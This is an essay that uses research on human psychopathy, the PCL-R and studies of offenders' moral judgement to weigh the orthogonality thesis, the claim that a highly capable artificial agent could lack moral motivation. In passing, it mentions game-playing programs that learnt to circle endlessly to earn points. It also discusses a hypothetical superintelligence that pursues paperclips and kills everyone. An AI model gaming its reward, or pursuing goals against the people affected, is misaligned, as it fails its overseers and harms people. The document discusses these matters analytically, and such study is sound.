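# What Human Psychopathy Shows About Capable Artificial Agents Without Moral Motivation

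## The orthogonality thesis, moral rationalism and psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality construct that combines callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation with, in most definitions, impulsive and antisocial conduct. Clinicians apply it mainly to offenders. Philosophers and AI researchers also use it as evidence in a dispute over whether intelligence brings moral concern with it. If it does, a machine far more capable than any human might behave well without being designed to; otherwise, its builders have to supply the moral concern themselves.

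An accountant might be able to explain exactly why defrauding pensioners is wrong, including who loses, why they would object and how a court would see it. She might still plan the fraud well and carry it out without feeling any reluctance. Some writers would say her case shows that a machine could also have moral knowledge and skill at planning without any moral motive. Others would point out that real people who resemble her often plan badly and end up in prison, which suggests that lacking a moral motive impairs intelligence to some degree. Both arguments draw conclusions about machines from facts about unusual humans, and both depend on the words "intelligent", "rational" and "psychopath", whose technical senses decide part of the argument in advance.

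### Intelligence without a fixed goal

The standard form of the claim about machines is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants as an end in itself. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which every point represents a possible agent.

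Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis and thinks "efficiency" would be a better word, since only the agent's ability to achieve its goals across a wide range of situations matters. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his own future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought the man irrational, and Bostrom takes no position on that. The man could still plan flawlessly around his odd preference, so he could be highly intelligent in the sense the thesis requires.

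The idea goes back to David Hume, who held that reason alone moves nobody to act and that some passion, or desire, must set the end. Bostrom uses Hume to answer the objection that enough intelligence would lead an agent to certain beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would motivate it. But he does not rest the thesis on Hume, and he lists ways it could hold even if beliefs can sometimes motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. High intelligence might never lead to beliefs that motivate by themselves. Or someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to belief or desire. An agent with overriding desires differs from the accountant because it has a moral motive, which its other desires outweigh. Bostrom's thesis is therefore broader than the claim that an agent could be wholly indifferent to morality.

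Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. He excludes such goals from the thesis. Bostrom adds that a very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated motives. None of these exceptions depends on whether the goal is moral.

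Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment, draws a more useful distinction. The weak form of the thesis is that an agent that pursues paperclips exists somewhere in the space of possible designs. The strong form is that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in how it reflects on itself, and that it faces no difficulty beyond that of making paperclips. Psychopathy bears on the two forms differently. If every human being without moral motivation also planned badly, the weak form would easily survive, because human brains occupy a tiny part of the space of designs. The strong form would look less secure, though perhaps only slightly, since the bad planning might result from how human brains are built.

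### Moral rationalism and the amoral agent

Moral rationalism is the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so they would motivate any fully rational agent. The best-known modern version is Michael Smith's, which the philosopher Zarpentine describes in order to argue against it. Smith's conceptual claim is that our concept of a moral requirement is the concept of a reason for action. His substantive claim is that such reasons exist and match the various moral requirements. From the conceptual claim, Smith infers that a person who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. For Smith, a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has every relevant true one, and deliberates correctly, which includes trying to bring her desires into a systematically justified whole. The substantive claim is true only if fully rational agents would converge on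 the same desires, and Smith is hopeful that they would.

An amoral agent can pursue goals and has moral understanding, in the sense that it knows what morality requires, but it lacks moral motivation. Philosophers call the human version the amoralist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) presents this figure as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements but remains indifferent to them. Philosophers have long disputed whether such a person really makes moral judgements. Internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act right without having at least some motivation to do it. On their view, an amoralist who calls fraud wrong does not really judge it to be wrong and is only reporting what other people call wrong. Externalists think that the link between judgement and motive is contingent, even if it is dependable in most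 people, and they accept that the amoralist does judge fraud to be wrong.

Philosophers remain divided over internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 41 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45 per cent towards externalism. He also argues that the outcome of this dispute matters less for machines than one might expect. Internalists make a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and do not deny that someone could teach moral philosophy superbly without caring about morality. If a machine stated that killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, internalists would say it had not made a sincere moral judgement, but that would not change what it did. This seems right, because to predict an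 agent's conduct it is enough to know that it can describe moral rules and that they do not motivate it.

Psychopaths matter to this argument because they seem to be real examples of amoral agents. Zarpentine argues that they lack normal feeling, that some of them may still be fully rational, and that Smith's convergence therefore fails. Rationalists can answer in two ways. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, finds defects in psychopaths' practical reason and concludes that rationalists can explain psychopaths' immorality as well as sentimentalists, who ground morality in emotion. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, examines one empirical argument against rationalism and judges rationalism perfectly compatible with the evidence that argument cites.

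This literature and the one on AI set different standards. A psychopath has to be fully rational in Smith's demanding sense to refute Smith, but only has to be good at getting what he wants to illustrate orthogonality. Evidence that psychopaths are not fully rational could therefore support Smith's view without weakening Bostrom's. Bostrom allows that moral facts might exist and might necessarily motivate anyone who fully grasped them, but an agent could lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them and still reason superbly about means. Evidence against Bostrom would have to concern planning, prediction and learning, so it matters exactly what psychopaths do badly.

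### How psychologists measure psychopathy

Psychopathy as a research category differs from the cold, clever villainy that the word suggests in ordinary speech. Much of the evidence depends on a single instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed. Sinnott-Armstrong's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* calls it the most famous way to measure psychopathy. A trained rater interviews the person at length, reads their prison, court or hospital files, and scores each of 20 items 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it applies in part and 2 if it clearly applies. The maximum total is 40, and a score of 30 is a common cut-off for calling someone a psychopath, although some European researchers use 25.

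The items fall mostly into two groups, or factors. Eight items make up the interpersonal-affective factor:

- glib charm, an inflated sense of one's own worth, pathological lying and manipulation;
- lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness and refusal to accept responsibility.

Ten items make up the antisocial factor:

- a need for stimulation, living off others, impulsivity, irresponsibility and a lack of realistic long-term goals;
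- poor control of behaviour, early behaviour problems, juvenile delinquency, breaches of conditional release and a varied criminal record.

Two further items, on promiscuity and on short marriages, count towards the total without belonging to either factor.

If the accountant scored the maximum on every interpersonal-affective item and zero on every antisocial one, she would have 16 points. Maximum scores on the two items outside both factors would bring her to 20. To reach the cutoff of 30, she would need at least ten points from the antisocial factor, half of those available. If she keeps her job, plans ahead and has no police record, she is not a psychopath by this measure, however little she cares about the pensioners.

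Researchers who select people at a cut-off of 30 have therefore already selected for impulsive and disorderly lives. Impulsivity and the lack of realistic long-term goals are themselves items on the list, so a finding that psychopaths plan poorly partly reflects how they were selected. The finding can still be informative, since a laboratory task can pick out a specific deficit that no interviewer would notice. But a result for psychopaths as a group is weak evidence about callousness alone, so studies that report the two factors separately are more useful for the question about machines than studies that report only the total.

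Prevalence is uncertain for related reasons. Sinnott-Armstrong describes psychopaths as few but responsible for a strikingly large proportion of serious crime. Writers often put them at about 1 per cent of adults. But a full PCL-R assessment needs files of the kind that prisons keep on inmates and nobody keeps on ordinary households. Surveys of the general population therefore use short screening versions or self-report questionnaires, and their estimates range from below 1 per cent to several per cent, depending on the instrument and the threshold. Estimates for North American prisoners are usually around 15 to 25 per cent. The score is also continuous, with no natural break at 30, so the count depends on where the cutoff is set. The people who most resemble the accountant, callous but with enough self-control to stay out of prison, are the hardest to count.

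### Possible, likely, or a product of the method

People in this debate tend to conflate three claims about machines: that capable amoral agents are possible, that they are likely, and that a particular way of building machines produces them. Each claim requires different evidence.

A single real case is enough to show that something is possible, so writers have offered psychopaths as an existence proof that capable agents can lack moral motivation. Yudkowsky explicitly treats orthogonality as the modest claim that at least one possible agent fits the description, not a claim about every design or about what engineers will choose to make. Bostrom likewise separates what is logically possible from what would be practically easy.

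Even if a capable artificial agent could lack moral motivation, it might be unlikely to. The philosopher Peter Railton has proposed that sensitivity to moral considerations and general problem-solving ability may have a common source. Dung observes that this is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis but goes against its spirit, because a superintelligence would then very probably, though not necessarily, have acceptable goals. The prevalence of psychopathy, perhaps one adult in a hundred, cannot be used to estimate how likely artificial agents are to lack moral motivation, because it reflects human genes and upbringing, and there is no comparable population of artificial agents to sample.

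Armstrong notes that a specific team will build the first advanced systems, with its own techniques and aims, and will probably be aiming for a narrow range of possible goals. He thinks that for designers, orthogonality is mainly a warning that high intelligence will not guarantee good goals. Dung's argument is more specific and concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying to raise a score. The rule that assigns the score, called the reward function, can be nearly anything, and the system becomes skilled at whatever earns points. Some game-playing programs have learnt to move in circles indefinitely because doing so earned points. Dung leaves open whether broad real-world ability could also come from almost any reward function and whether his argument applies to systems that learn in other ways, and studies of prisoners cannot answer either question.

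Both supporters and critics of the orthogonality thesis confuse what is possible with what is probable. Supporters treat one capable psychopath as if it showed that amoral machines are probable, while critics treat the typical psychopath's poor outcomes in life as if they showed that a capable one could not exist.

### What people assume about clever machines

The evidence suggests that most people, unlike Bostrom, assume intelligence and morality go together. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine pre-registered studies with a stated total of 3,895 participants (the sample sizes they list add up to 3,913). In one study, 695 people in the United Kingdom read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. They were told that experts had found the man or system to be extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants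 expected a highly intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was the man or the machine. They also inferred intelligence from morality, and thought an immoral Tom was particularly unintelligent.

Earlier participants might have used "moral" to mean only that a clever machine would know the rules better. Myers and Everett therefore asked later participants about moral competence and moral motivation separately, and told them to understand intelligence purely as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has, which is close to Bostrom's sense. Competence covered knowing moral norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes and explaining why an act was right or wrong. Motivation covered concern to avoid harm, to help and to be fair. In one study participants rated an unintelligent agent, read that a breakthrough had made it superhumanly intelligent, and rated it again. Ratings of competence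 rose more, but ratings of motivation also rose, by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI (OmegaAI) and 0.56 for the human (Tom). In the last study Myers and Everett asked directly how far the breakthrough would change the agent's moral motivation. Participants expected a clear increase, of about the same size for the AI and the human.

In the study with repeated ratings, added intelligence made OmegaAI seem much more trustworthy but had no reliable effect on how trustworthy Tom seemed. Greater intelligence raised the perceived danger of AI in some of the studies, lowered it in others and made no difference in the rest.

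These results come from British online volunteers responding to short written scenarios, and they show what people believe about machines, not how machines behave. Participants may also have assumed that responsible developers would make sure the machine behaved well, though Myers and Everett think this explanation fits poorly with scenarios in which the breakthrough concerned intelligence alone. The popular belief has some support from current products, since Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that more capable AI systems tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this to expensive and deliberate safety training, and hold that an equally capable model without such training does not show the same agreement.

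## The argument that psychopaths prove amoral agency possible

In full, the argument from psychopaths to amoral machines has five steps:

1. Some humans pursue their goals competently, know what morality requires and remain unmoved by it.
2. Whatever is actual is possible.
3. So an agent can be competent without moral motivation.
4. Greater intelligence adds no requirement of moral motivation.
5. So a superintelligent amoral agent is possible.

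Whatever is actual is possible, so step 3 follows, provided that "competent" means the same there as in step 1. A man who is good at getting what he wants within the hour proves only that short-term skill can exist without moral motivation, not that the long-term planning people worry about in machines can exist without it.

Most opponents attack step 1, but on different grounds. Maibom and Kennett doubt that psychopaths are competent. Internalists doubt that psychopaths really judge anything to be wrong. Some Kantians think wrongdoers are defective agents and so can teach us little about agents that function properly.

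Other critics attack step 4, and Dung answers several of them. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon hold that a superintelligence could reconsider its goals and so should recognise that making paperclips is not worthwhile. Olle Häggström argues from the assumptions that objective moral truths exist, that we can know them, and that sincere moral judgement always motivates, which together imply that a superintelligence would be moral. The human evidence matters to this objection too, because a psychopath who sincerely judged fraud wrong and felt no reluctance to commit it would refute the assumption about motivation. Railton proposes that moral sensitivity and problem-solving have a common source and cites psychopaths' cognitive deficits as support, but he can still accept step 5.

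A single competent psychopath unmoved by morality would refute the claim that morality moves every competent agent, even if the other 999 psychopaths in a thousand planned very badly. But the refutation would hold whether one competent agent in ten is amoral or one in ten billion, so we can't infer from it how common such agents are.

The argument is also limited by the ability of the psychopath it cites. Suppose someone claims that morality moves every agent above a certain level of ability. An amoral accountant refutes this claim for any level below her own, but not for higher ones. A defender can therefore always raise the threshold, but must then explain what changes there. Armstrong wanted to force this kind of explanation. In an early draft of his paper, he said the paper would succeed if people who expect clever machines to be moral had to argue for that view instead of assuming it.

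### The moral variety of clever people

Armstrong's own human evidence begins with scientists and mathematicians, the stereotypical examples of high intelligence, whose ethics he finds "all over the map". He calls Darwin very humanitarian, Newton vindictive and Edison commercially belligerent. He considers Wernher von Braun, who built rockets for Nazi Germany and later for the United States, amoral. His examples of genuine evil include Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons experiments on prisoners, and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent letter bombs. Armstrong says only that these cases "hint" that high intelligence has little effect on ethics, and he notes that many scientists were entirely conventional for their time.

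Armstrong's list is better evidence that intelligence does not determine people's goals than that it can exist without any moral motivation. Kaczynski published a long justification of his campaign, and someone with terrible convictions is not indifferent to right and wrong. A vindictive man may be scrupulous when his pride is not at stake. Von Braun is the only person on the list included as an example of indifference. A handful of famous names cannot rule out a correlation between intelligence and good conduct, but Armstrong does not need to rule one out, because a correlation would still allow exceptions such as Ishii.

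The five steps don't show why a machine could have a human's motives, so Armstrong also assumes that if people can build human-level AI at all, they could build one with a goal similar to any that a human has had. This assumption is safest for a whole brain emulation, a digital copy of one person's brain, which would copy the person's indifference along with everything else. Nobody has made such a copy. For other designs, Armstrong relies on the weaker points that evolution has already produced minds like ours and that engineers will probably model AI on the human mind, their only example of general intelligence.

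Armstrong argues that human goals already range from those of religious saints to those of serial killers, and that designers could extend this range. They might take a charity worker devoted to saving distant lives and replace "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips", though he admits this is speculative. He also points to what people will do for a salary, including organising the logistics of genocide. These employees want money for ordinary reasons and treat the task as a means to it, but a machine could have the same task as its final goal. The example is useful because it does not depend on psychopathy. People with normal feelings can plan monstrous projects well, so skill at planning does not seem to depend on whether the project is decent.

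Armstrong makes a similar point about whole societies. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must name some goal that no efficient agent could have. Armstrong counts a society as an agent, so even a rich and highly motivated society could not achieve that goal, which he thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature. Many societies have pursued appalling aims efficiently, but their members usually trusted and helped one another, and that cooperation may have drawn on ordinary moral motives. These societies show that a group can pursue immoral goals competently, but they leave open whether a society of people with no moral motives could hold together.

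### Zarpentine against Smith

Zarpentine disputes Smith's claim that fully rational agents would converge on the same desires, relying on experiments by the psychologist James Blair. Blair described transgressions to psychopathic and non-psychopathic offenders in English prisons and asked whether each act was permissible, how serious it was and whether its permissibility depended on an authority's rules. Some were moral transgressions, such as hitting someone, which affect other people's rights or welfare. Others, such as wearing pyjamas to school, broke only a social convention. Only the non-psychopaths treated the two kinds differently. In other studies, psychopaths showed unusually weak bodily responses to other people's distress.

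Zarpentine concludes from this that psychopaths have an emotional defect, not a rational one, so he thinks they threaten convergence. He compares them to the philosopher Philippa Foot's amoral man, who treats the moral "should" as most people treat the "should" of etiquette.

Zarpentine considers two replies that Smith might make. One is that a psychopath's desires would fail Smith's test of systematic justification, which requires that general principles explain and support them. Zarpentine answers that Smith cannot build the right values into the test. Smith defines what is desirable as what fully rational agents would want, so his argument would be circular if he counted agents as fully rational only when they wanted the right things. Without that restriction, a psychopath's desires might pass, because "always put my own interests first" is as general as any ethical principle.

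Smith also replies that the amoralist is intellectually arrogant, because he holds to his opinion about what rational people would want although nearly everyone disagrees and he can give no reason for trusting himself over them. Zarpentine points out that Smith admits convergence is not guaranteed, which gives the amoralist some reason for doubt. Even if people did converge, the cause might not be reason. Smith regards growing agreement about slavery and women's rights as progress achieved by argument, but Richard Rorty attributed the moral progress of the last two centuries to "sad and sentimental stories" that changed how people felt. A psychopath who is not moved by such stories could reasonably doubt that they track anything he has reason to want. This defends him against the charge of arrogance, but it does not show that the convergence Smith describes would fail to occur.

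Zarpentine's main argument also has a gap. No human meets Smith's standard of full rationality, which excludes even a single false belief, so a real psychopath cannot be a direct counterexample. Zarpentine needs a claim about what a psychopath would want if all his errors were corrected and he deliberated perfectly, and Blair's experiments do not test this. Zarpentine first says that some psychopaths "may be fully rational" but soon afterwards refers to the existence of rational psychopaths as if he had established it.

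Blair's result is also a problem for the five-step argument. If psychopaths cannot tell a moral rule from a convention, they may not know what morality requires, and their indifference may then be partly due to ignorance. Zarpentine replies that, by ordinary standards, they clearly do make moral judgements. The evidence is mixed, and Sinnott-Armstrong notes that psychopaths tend to do well on a modified version of the task.

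### The reply that psychopaths are not fully rational

Smith's defenders can also reject Zarpentine's division between emotional and rational defects. Wonderly surveys their arguments in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*. Maibom points out that someone who feels little fear may fail to learn from punishment, and that learning from punishment is a rational ability. An emotional defect could then damage moral conduct by impairing practical reason. Kennett adds that Kant himself thought people need moral feeling to be receptive to reason. So evidence that psychopaths lack certain emotions does not show that their reason is intact.

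The same philosophers find defects of reason in how psychopaths run their lives. According to Maibom, psychopaths overestimate their abilities, are inattentive and don't change course when things go badly, so they often fail to do what their own goals require. Kennett describes goals that psychopaths abandon within a day. A psychopath might plan to become a professional athlete, then decide to be a doctor instead, with no training for either career. She also cites a man in Robert Hare's work whose conduct she and Steve Matthews call "not just immoral" but "stupid". He was on his way to a party and wanted beer but had forgotten his wallet. Rather than walk home for it, he picked up a heavy piece of wood, robbed a petrol station and seriously injured the attendant.

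This is a serious objection because the man fails by his own standards. He wanted an easy evening but risked years in prison to avoid a short walk. If everyone without moral motivation behaved like this, no one would fit the description in step 1 of the argument.

But poor reasoning does not seem to explain psychopaths' moral failure. Shaun Nichols, whose argument Wonderly also reports, observes that very young children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities can distinguish moral rules from conventions. These groups reason less well than most psychopaths, so whatever psychopaths lack is probably not general reasoning ability. Wonderly also asks why psychopaths' moral deficits are so much more severe than their rational ones. If irrationality caused the immorality, we would expect the two to be closer in severity.

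Kennett also thinks rationality requires more than skill at reaching goals. On her view, a rational agent must be able to ask whether a desire gives her any reason to act, and to control herself accordingly. Self-control clearly matters to a long fraud, but the accountant could pursue money with great discipline while having no interest in whether her desire for it was worth having. Wonderly notes that some philosophers would not call this irrational, because they would say she has merely left one of her rational capacities unused.

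### The psychopath as a defective agent

Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, holds that any immoral agent is defective as an agent, however well he plans. Her central claim, as Garnett states it in a review of her book *Self-Constitution*, is that the principles of practical reason, including the foundations of morality, are constitutive of agency, so anyone who tries to act is already trying to conform to them.

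Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard’s Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, explains "constitutive" with Korsgaard's example of a house. A house exists to provide shelter, so it must have walls and a roof. A shabbily built house is bad by a standard that comes from what houses are for. Korsgaard thinks actions have such a standard too. In her view, to act, a person must make herself the cause of something, which requires a self that stands above her impulses and chooses between them. She also holds that nobody can choose for a reason that applies only to a single case, so every choice commits the agent to a universal principle. This is what Kant's categorical imperative demands, in the version that says to act only on principles one could will as universal laws.

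On this theory, an immoral act fails to make the person who does it the unified author of her action. Unity comes in degrees, so she is still an agent, but a poor one. A Kantian can therefore argue that psychopaths are not a counterexample to the theory, just as a leaking house does not prove that houses need not keep out rain.

The move to universal laws is a weak point in the derivation, and Pauer-Studer says it needs justification. A principle can apply to every occasion in one person's life without being one that everyone could follow. "Take whatever I can get away with" covers all the accountant's future choices, but nothing about choosing seems to require her to will that others act on it.

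Even if the derivation succeeds, the defect it identifies need not make anyone less able to reach their goals. Pauer-Studer objects that people often do evil after careful reflection and planning, and that people committed to evil may be well unified. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, likewise argues that Korsgaard cannot account for evil people and their actions. Suppose the accountant moves small sums for ten years, keeps two sets of books and never spends enough to attract attention. Korsgaard may be right that she is less of an agent than her honest colleague, but this supposed defect has no obvious effect on her plans, and the pensioners still lose their money.

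Kennett and Matthews offer a version of the charge that does predict an effect. They argue that the capacities that keep a person's plans coherent over time also make her responsive to moral claims, so rational amoral agents are unlikely to exist. This would make the psychopath's defect a practical handicap. Their evidence comes from child development and the erratic lives of psychopaths. It shows at most that coherent planning and moral responsiveness usually occur together in humans, not that one is impossible without the other.

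Korsgaard's own account of bad characters helps the case for amoral agency. Drawing on Plato, she allows that the wrong law can govern a person, such as a principle of honour, prudence or obsession. Pauer-Studer thinks this contradicts Korsgaard's derivation of morality, which identifies an autonomous will with a moral one. The account also fits Bostrom's paperclip maker rather well, since a single obsession would organise everything that machine did.

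Pauer-Studer's solution is to treat the categorical imperative as constitutive of the practice of morality rather than of agency. She compares morality to a game. A basketball player who rejects the basic rules stops being a basketball player. Someone who rejects the basic rules of morality may likewise lose her identity as a moral agent, but she is still an agent. This version of Kantian ethics is compatible with capable amoral agents.

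### Real psychopaths and imagined villains

Philosophers already had imaginary examples of amoral agents, so they could have made the case for amoral agency without psychopaths. The best known example is the "ideally coherent Caligula", a version of the Roman emperor who enjoys torturing people and whose values are perfectly consistent. The philosopher Sharon Street uses him to illustrate her view that a person's reasons depend on what follows from her existing values. Guardo reports in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* that Street thinks such a Caligula is entirely possible and would have conclusive reasons to torture others for fun. She mentions him alongside an equally coherent grass-counter and hand-clasper in a passage quoted in the blog post *Moral lottery* (2011).

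Street merely stipulates that Caligula is coherent. Korsgaard would reply that the description hides a contradiction, and imagining him in more detail will not settle which of them is right. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an online essay, makes a similar objection to imaginary paperclip makers. One can also imagine a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it rejects, but nobody takes this as a reason to expect an advanced AI to reject evolution.

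A real person is better evidence than an imagined one because nobody has to assume that her traits can coexist. If one competent human being lacks moral motivation, then no contradiction or law of nature prevents it, regardless of what philosophers can imagine. But this implies little about greater intelligence. In the essay's example, some clever people are creationists, yet the essay still expects a machine that reasons well in general to accept evolution.

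Real cases can also answer questions that imaginary ones cannot. Wonderly reports that psychopaths often know that people admire generosity and condemn deceit, and that some use this knowledge to pass themselves off as generous or honest. They have learnt enough about morality to exploit other people's trust without becoming trustworthy themselves. *The domain of orthogonality*, another online essay, asks whether an agent could predict human behaviour without knowing the morals that guide it. Wonderly's report suggests that even if an agent needed this knowledge to deal skilfully with people, it might not gain any moral concern from it. Caligula could not provide evidence of this, because his inventor decides what he knows and how it affects him.

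But Caligula has other advantages over real psychopaths as an example. He has a stable purpose, whereas Wonderly describes real psychopaths as rarely committed to evil and not especially sadistic, and Kennett thinks their goals are often fleeting. Their indifference also comes with impulsiveness, restlessness and a particular upbringing, so it is hard to tell which of these causes their failures, and they may not be wholly indifferent. An imaginary agent can be free of these complications and as intelligent as its inventor likes.

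Coherence does not guarantee competence, though. Guardo imagines a believer called Shannon who usually accepts what the evidence makes likely, but who thinks she should not draw a conclusion that would make her severely depressed. He regards her as peculiar but possible. Her beliefs might be consistent with her own standards, but she would still fail to avoid a danger if believing in it would make her severely depressed. A Caligula with coherent values could be just as inept, so to illustrate orthogonality we must also stipulate that he is good at prediction and planning.

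Imaginary agents are no better than real ones as a guide to how common amoral agents would be. Street compares the belief that we have found moral truths independent of our own attitudes to an unfounded belief that one has won the lottery. Since countless other possible beings would value different things, she thinks we would probably be among the losers. *Moral lottery* replies that the main problem with the analogy is the odds she assigns, because anyone can imagine as many beings as they like, and how many of those beings lack moral motives depends on who imagines them.

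The most useful example for the five-step argument would be a real person with Caligula's steadiness who kept to a plan for decades, understood what morality required and was never motivated to do it. The evidence on whether any psychopath fits that description comes from clinicians and experimenters.

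## Whether real psychopaths are both competent and indifferent to morality

The first step of the argument requires people who pursue their goals competently and know what is morally required of them, but are not moved by it. Researchers have studied psychopaths' moral knowledge and feelings largely in prisons, and their competence largely in workplaces. They have rarely tested the same people for both, so even good evidence from each setting would not prove that one person can be both competent and knowingly indifferent to morality.

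### What psychopaths know about right and wrong

Blair found that psychopathic offenders did not separate moral from conventional transgressions, which suggested that they might not understand morality. But as Levy (2014) notes in *Psychopaths and blame*, the offenders in Blair's small sample tended to deny that any transgression was acceptable, even if an authority allowed it. One would expect someone with no grasp of morality to make the opposite mistake, and to think that hitting a classmate is fine if the teacher permits it. Prisoners who understood the difference might also have condemned everything to seem reformed.

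In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl designed a version of the task that removes this temptation. They gave 109 imprisoned offenders, with varying degrees of psychopathy, a list of wrongful acts and asked them to pick out those that would be wrong even if no rule or law forbade them. The offenders knew in advance how many such acts the list contained, so they could not simply condemn everything. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but IQ and other factors did. The researchers concluded only that there is too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

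Levy objects that the forced choice made the task easier. Someone who knows that half the acts belong in one group can rank them by how much they upset people and split the list in half. Levy also points out that offenders with higher scores on the affective items, such as callousness, did worse. Those items come closest to measuring indifference, so the result for the total score may hide a weakness in the most callous offenders. Since even three-year-olds can distinguish the two kinds of wrong, a perfect score would show only modest moral understanding. But an agent that can sort acts this way knows enough to predict what most people will disapprove of.

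Other researchers have used harder cases. In sacrificial dilemmas, participants decide whether to harm one person to save several, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a train from killing five people. In tests based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, they rank the reasons for and against an act such as stealing a drug to save a dying wife, and score higher if they prefer general principles to self-interest. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) pooled both kinds of research in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* Across 27 samples with 4,376 participants, psychopathy correlated at 0.14 with atypical answers (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22). This correlation accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation between people.

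The true figure may be even smaller. The correlation was 0.18 in published samples and 0.03 in unpublished ones, although the difference was just short of statistical significance. Marshall and colleagues also counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as atypical, though many moral philosophers think that sacrifice is the right answer. But most samples were students or members of the public who filled in questionnaires about themselves. Only six used the PCL-R, and the largest of those had 90 participants. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that people with more psychopathic traits do not have a severe general deficit in moral judgement, but weaker evidence about psychopaths in the clinical sense.

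Marshall and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that psychopathic people understand morality but do not care to act on it, a view they take from a 2010 experiment by Maaike Cima and colleagues. The dilemmas do not measure whether people care, so researchers infer indifference from normal answers to the dilemmas and criminal conduct outside the laboratory. But people commit crimes for many reasons besides indifference.

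Asking people what matters to them measures indifference a little more directly. In a second analysis, of nine samples, Marshall and colleagues found that more psychopathic people gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and to fairness (−0.17) when they judged whether something was wrong. *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders* (Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl, 2011) reports the same pattern among 222 male offenders. These correlations are somewhat larger than the one for atypical judgement, as we would expect if psychopathy affected concern more than knowledge. They are still modest, and they indicate less concern about harm, not a complete lack of it.

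Tassy and colleagues (2013) separated judgement from choice more directly in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. They asked 102 students whether the act described in each of a set of dilemmas was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with stronger psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, were more willing to say they would sacrifice someone, but they were no more likely to call the sacrifice acceptable. The argument depends on this gap between judgement and motive, although the study found it only in students' predictions about imaginary emergencies.

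A study of American online workers asked some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. If psychopathy affected only people's knowledge of social standards, it should have had the same relation to both sets of answers. If it affected only their personal standards, it should have had no relation to their answers about society. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, the results suggest that psychopathy affects both. So people with more psychopathic traits may have slightly mistaken ideas about what others accept, as well as laxer standards of their own.

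### Taking other people's perspective on request

To manipulate people, someone has to work out what they see, believe and feel. Most studies have found that psychopaths can do this, which is puzzling, since they often behave as if other people had no point of view. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) proposed an explanation in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*. They assessed 106 male offenders in a high-security prison with the PCL-R and showed them pictures of a human figure in a room with dots on the walls. The men reported how many dots they could see on some trials, and how many the figure could see on others.

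Most people are slower to report how many dots they see when the figure sees a different number. They seem to register its perspective automatically, even though doing so hinders them. This slowing was weaker in men with higher PCL-R scores. When the men had to report what the figure saw, however, their own view interfered about equally regardless of their score. High scorers could take the figure's perspective when the task required it, but were less likely to do so otherwise. The slowing was also weaker in men with more assault charges, which links this rather artificial task to behaviour outside the laboratory.

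Psychologists disagree about whether the task measures mind-reading. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* describes the alternative view that people respond to the figure without thinking about its mind. A figure that faces left may draw attention to the left, as an arrow would. If so, the high scorers were better at ignoring an irrelevant cue, and the result provides little evidence about their interest in other people.

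*Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (2013), by Harma Meffert and colleagues, reports a similar pattern, found by a different method, in an experiment on empathy. The researchers scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while they watched films of hands that caressed, hurt or rejected one another. They also touched and slapped the participants' own hands to find the brain regions that responded to first-hand experience. When the offenders simply watched the films, they showed less activity in these regions than the other men. When the researchers told them to feel with the people in the films, most of the difference disappeared.

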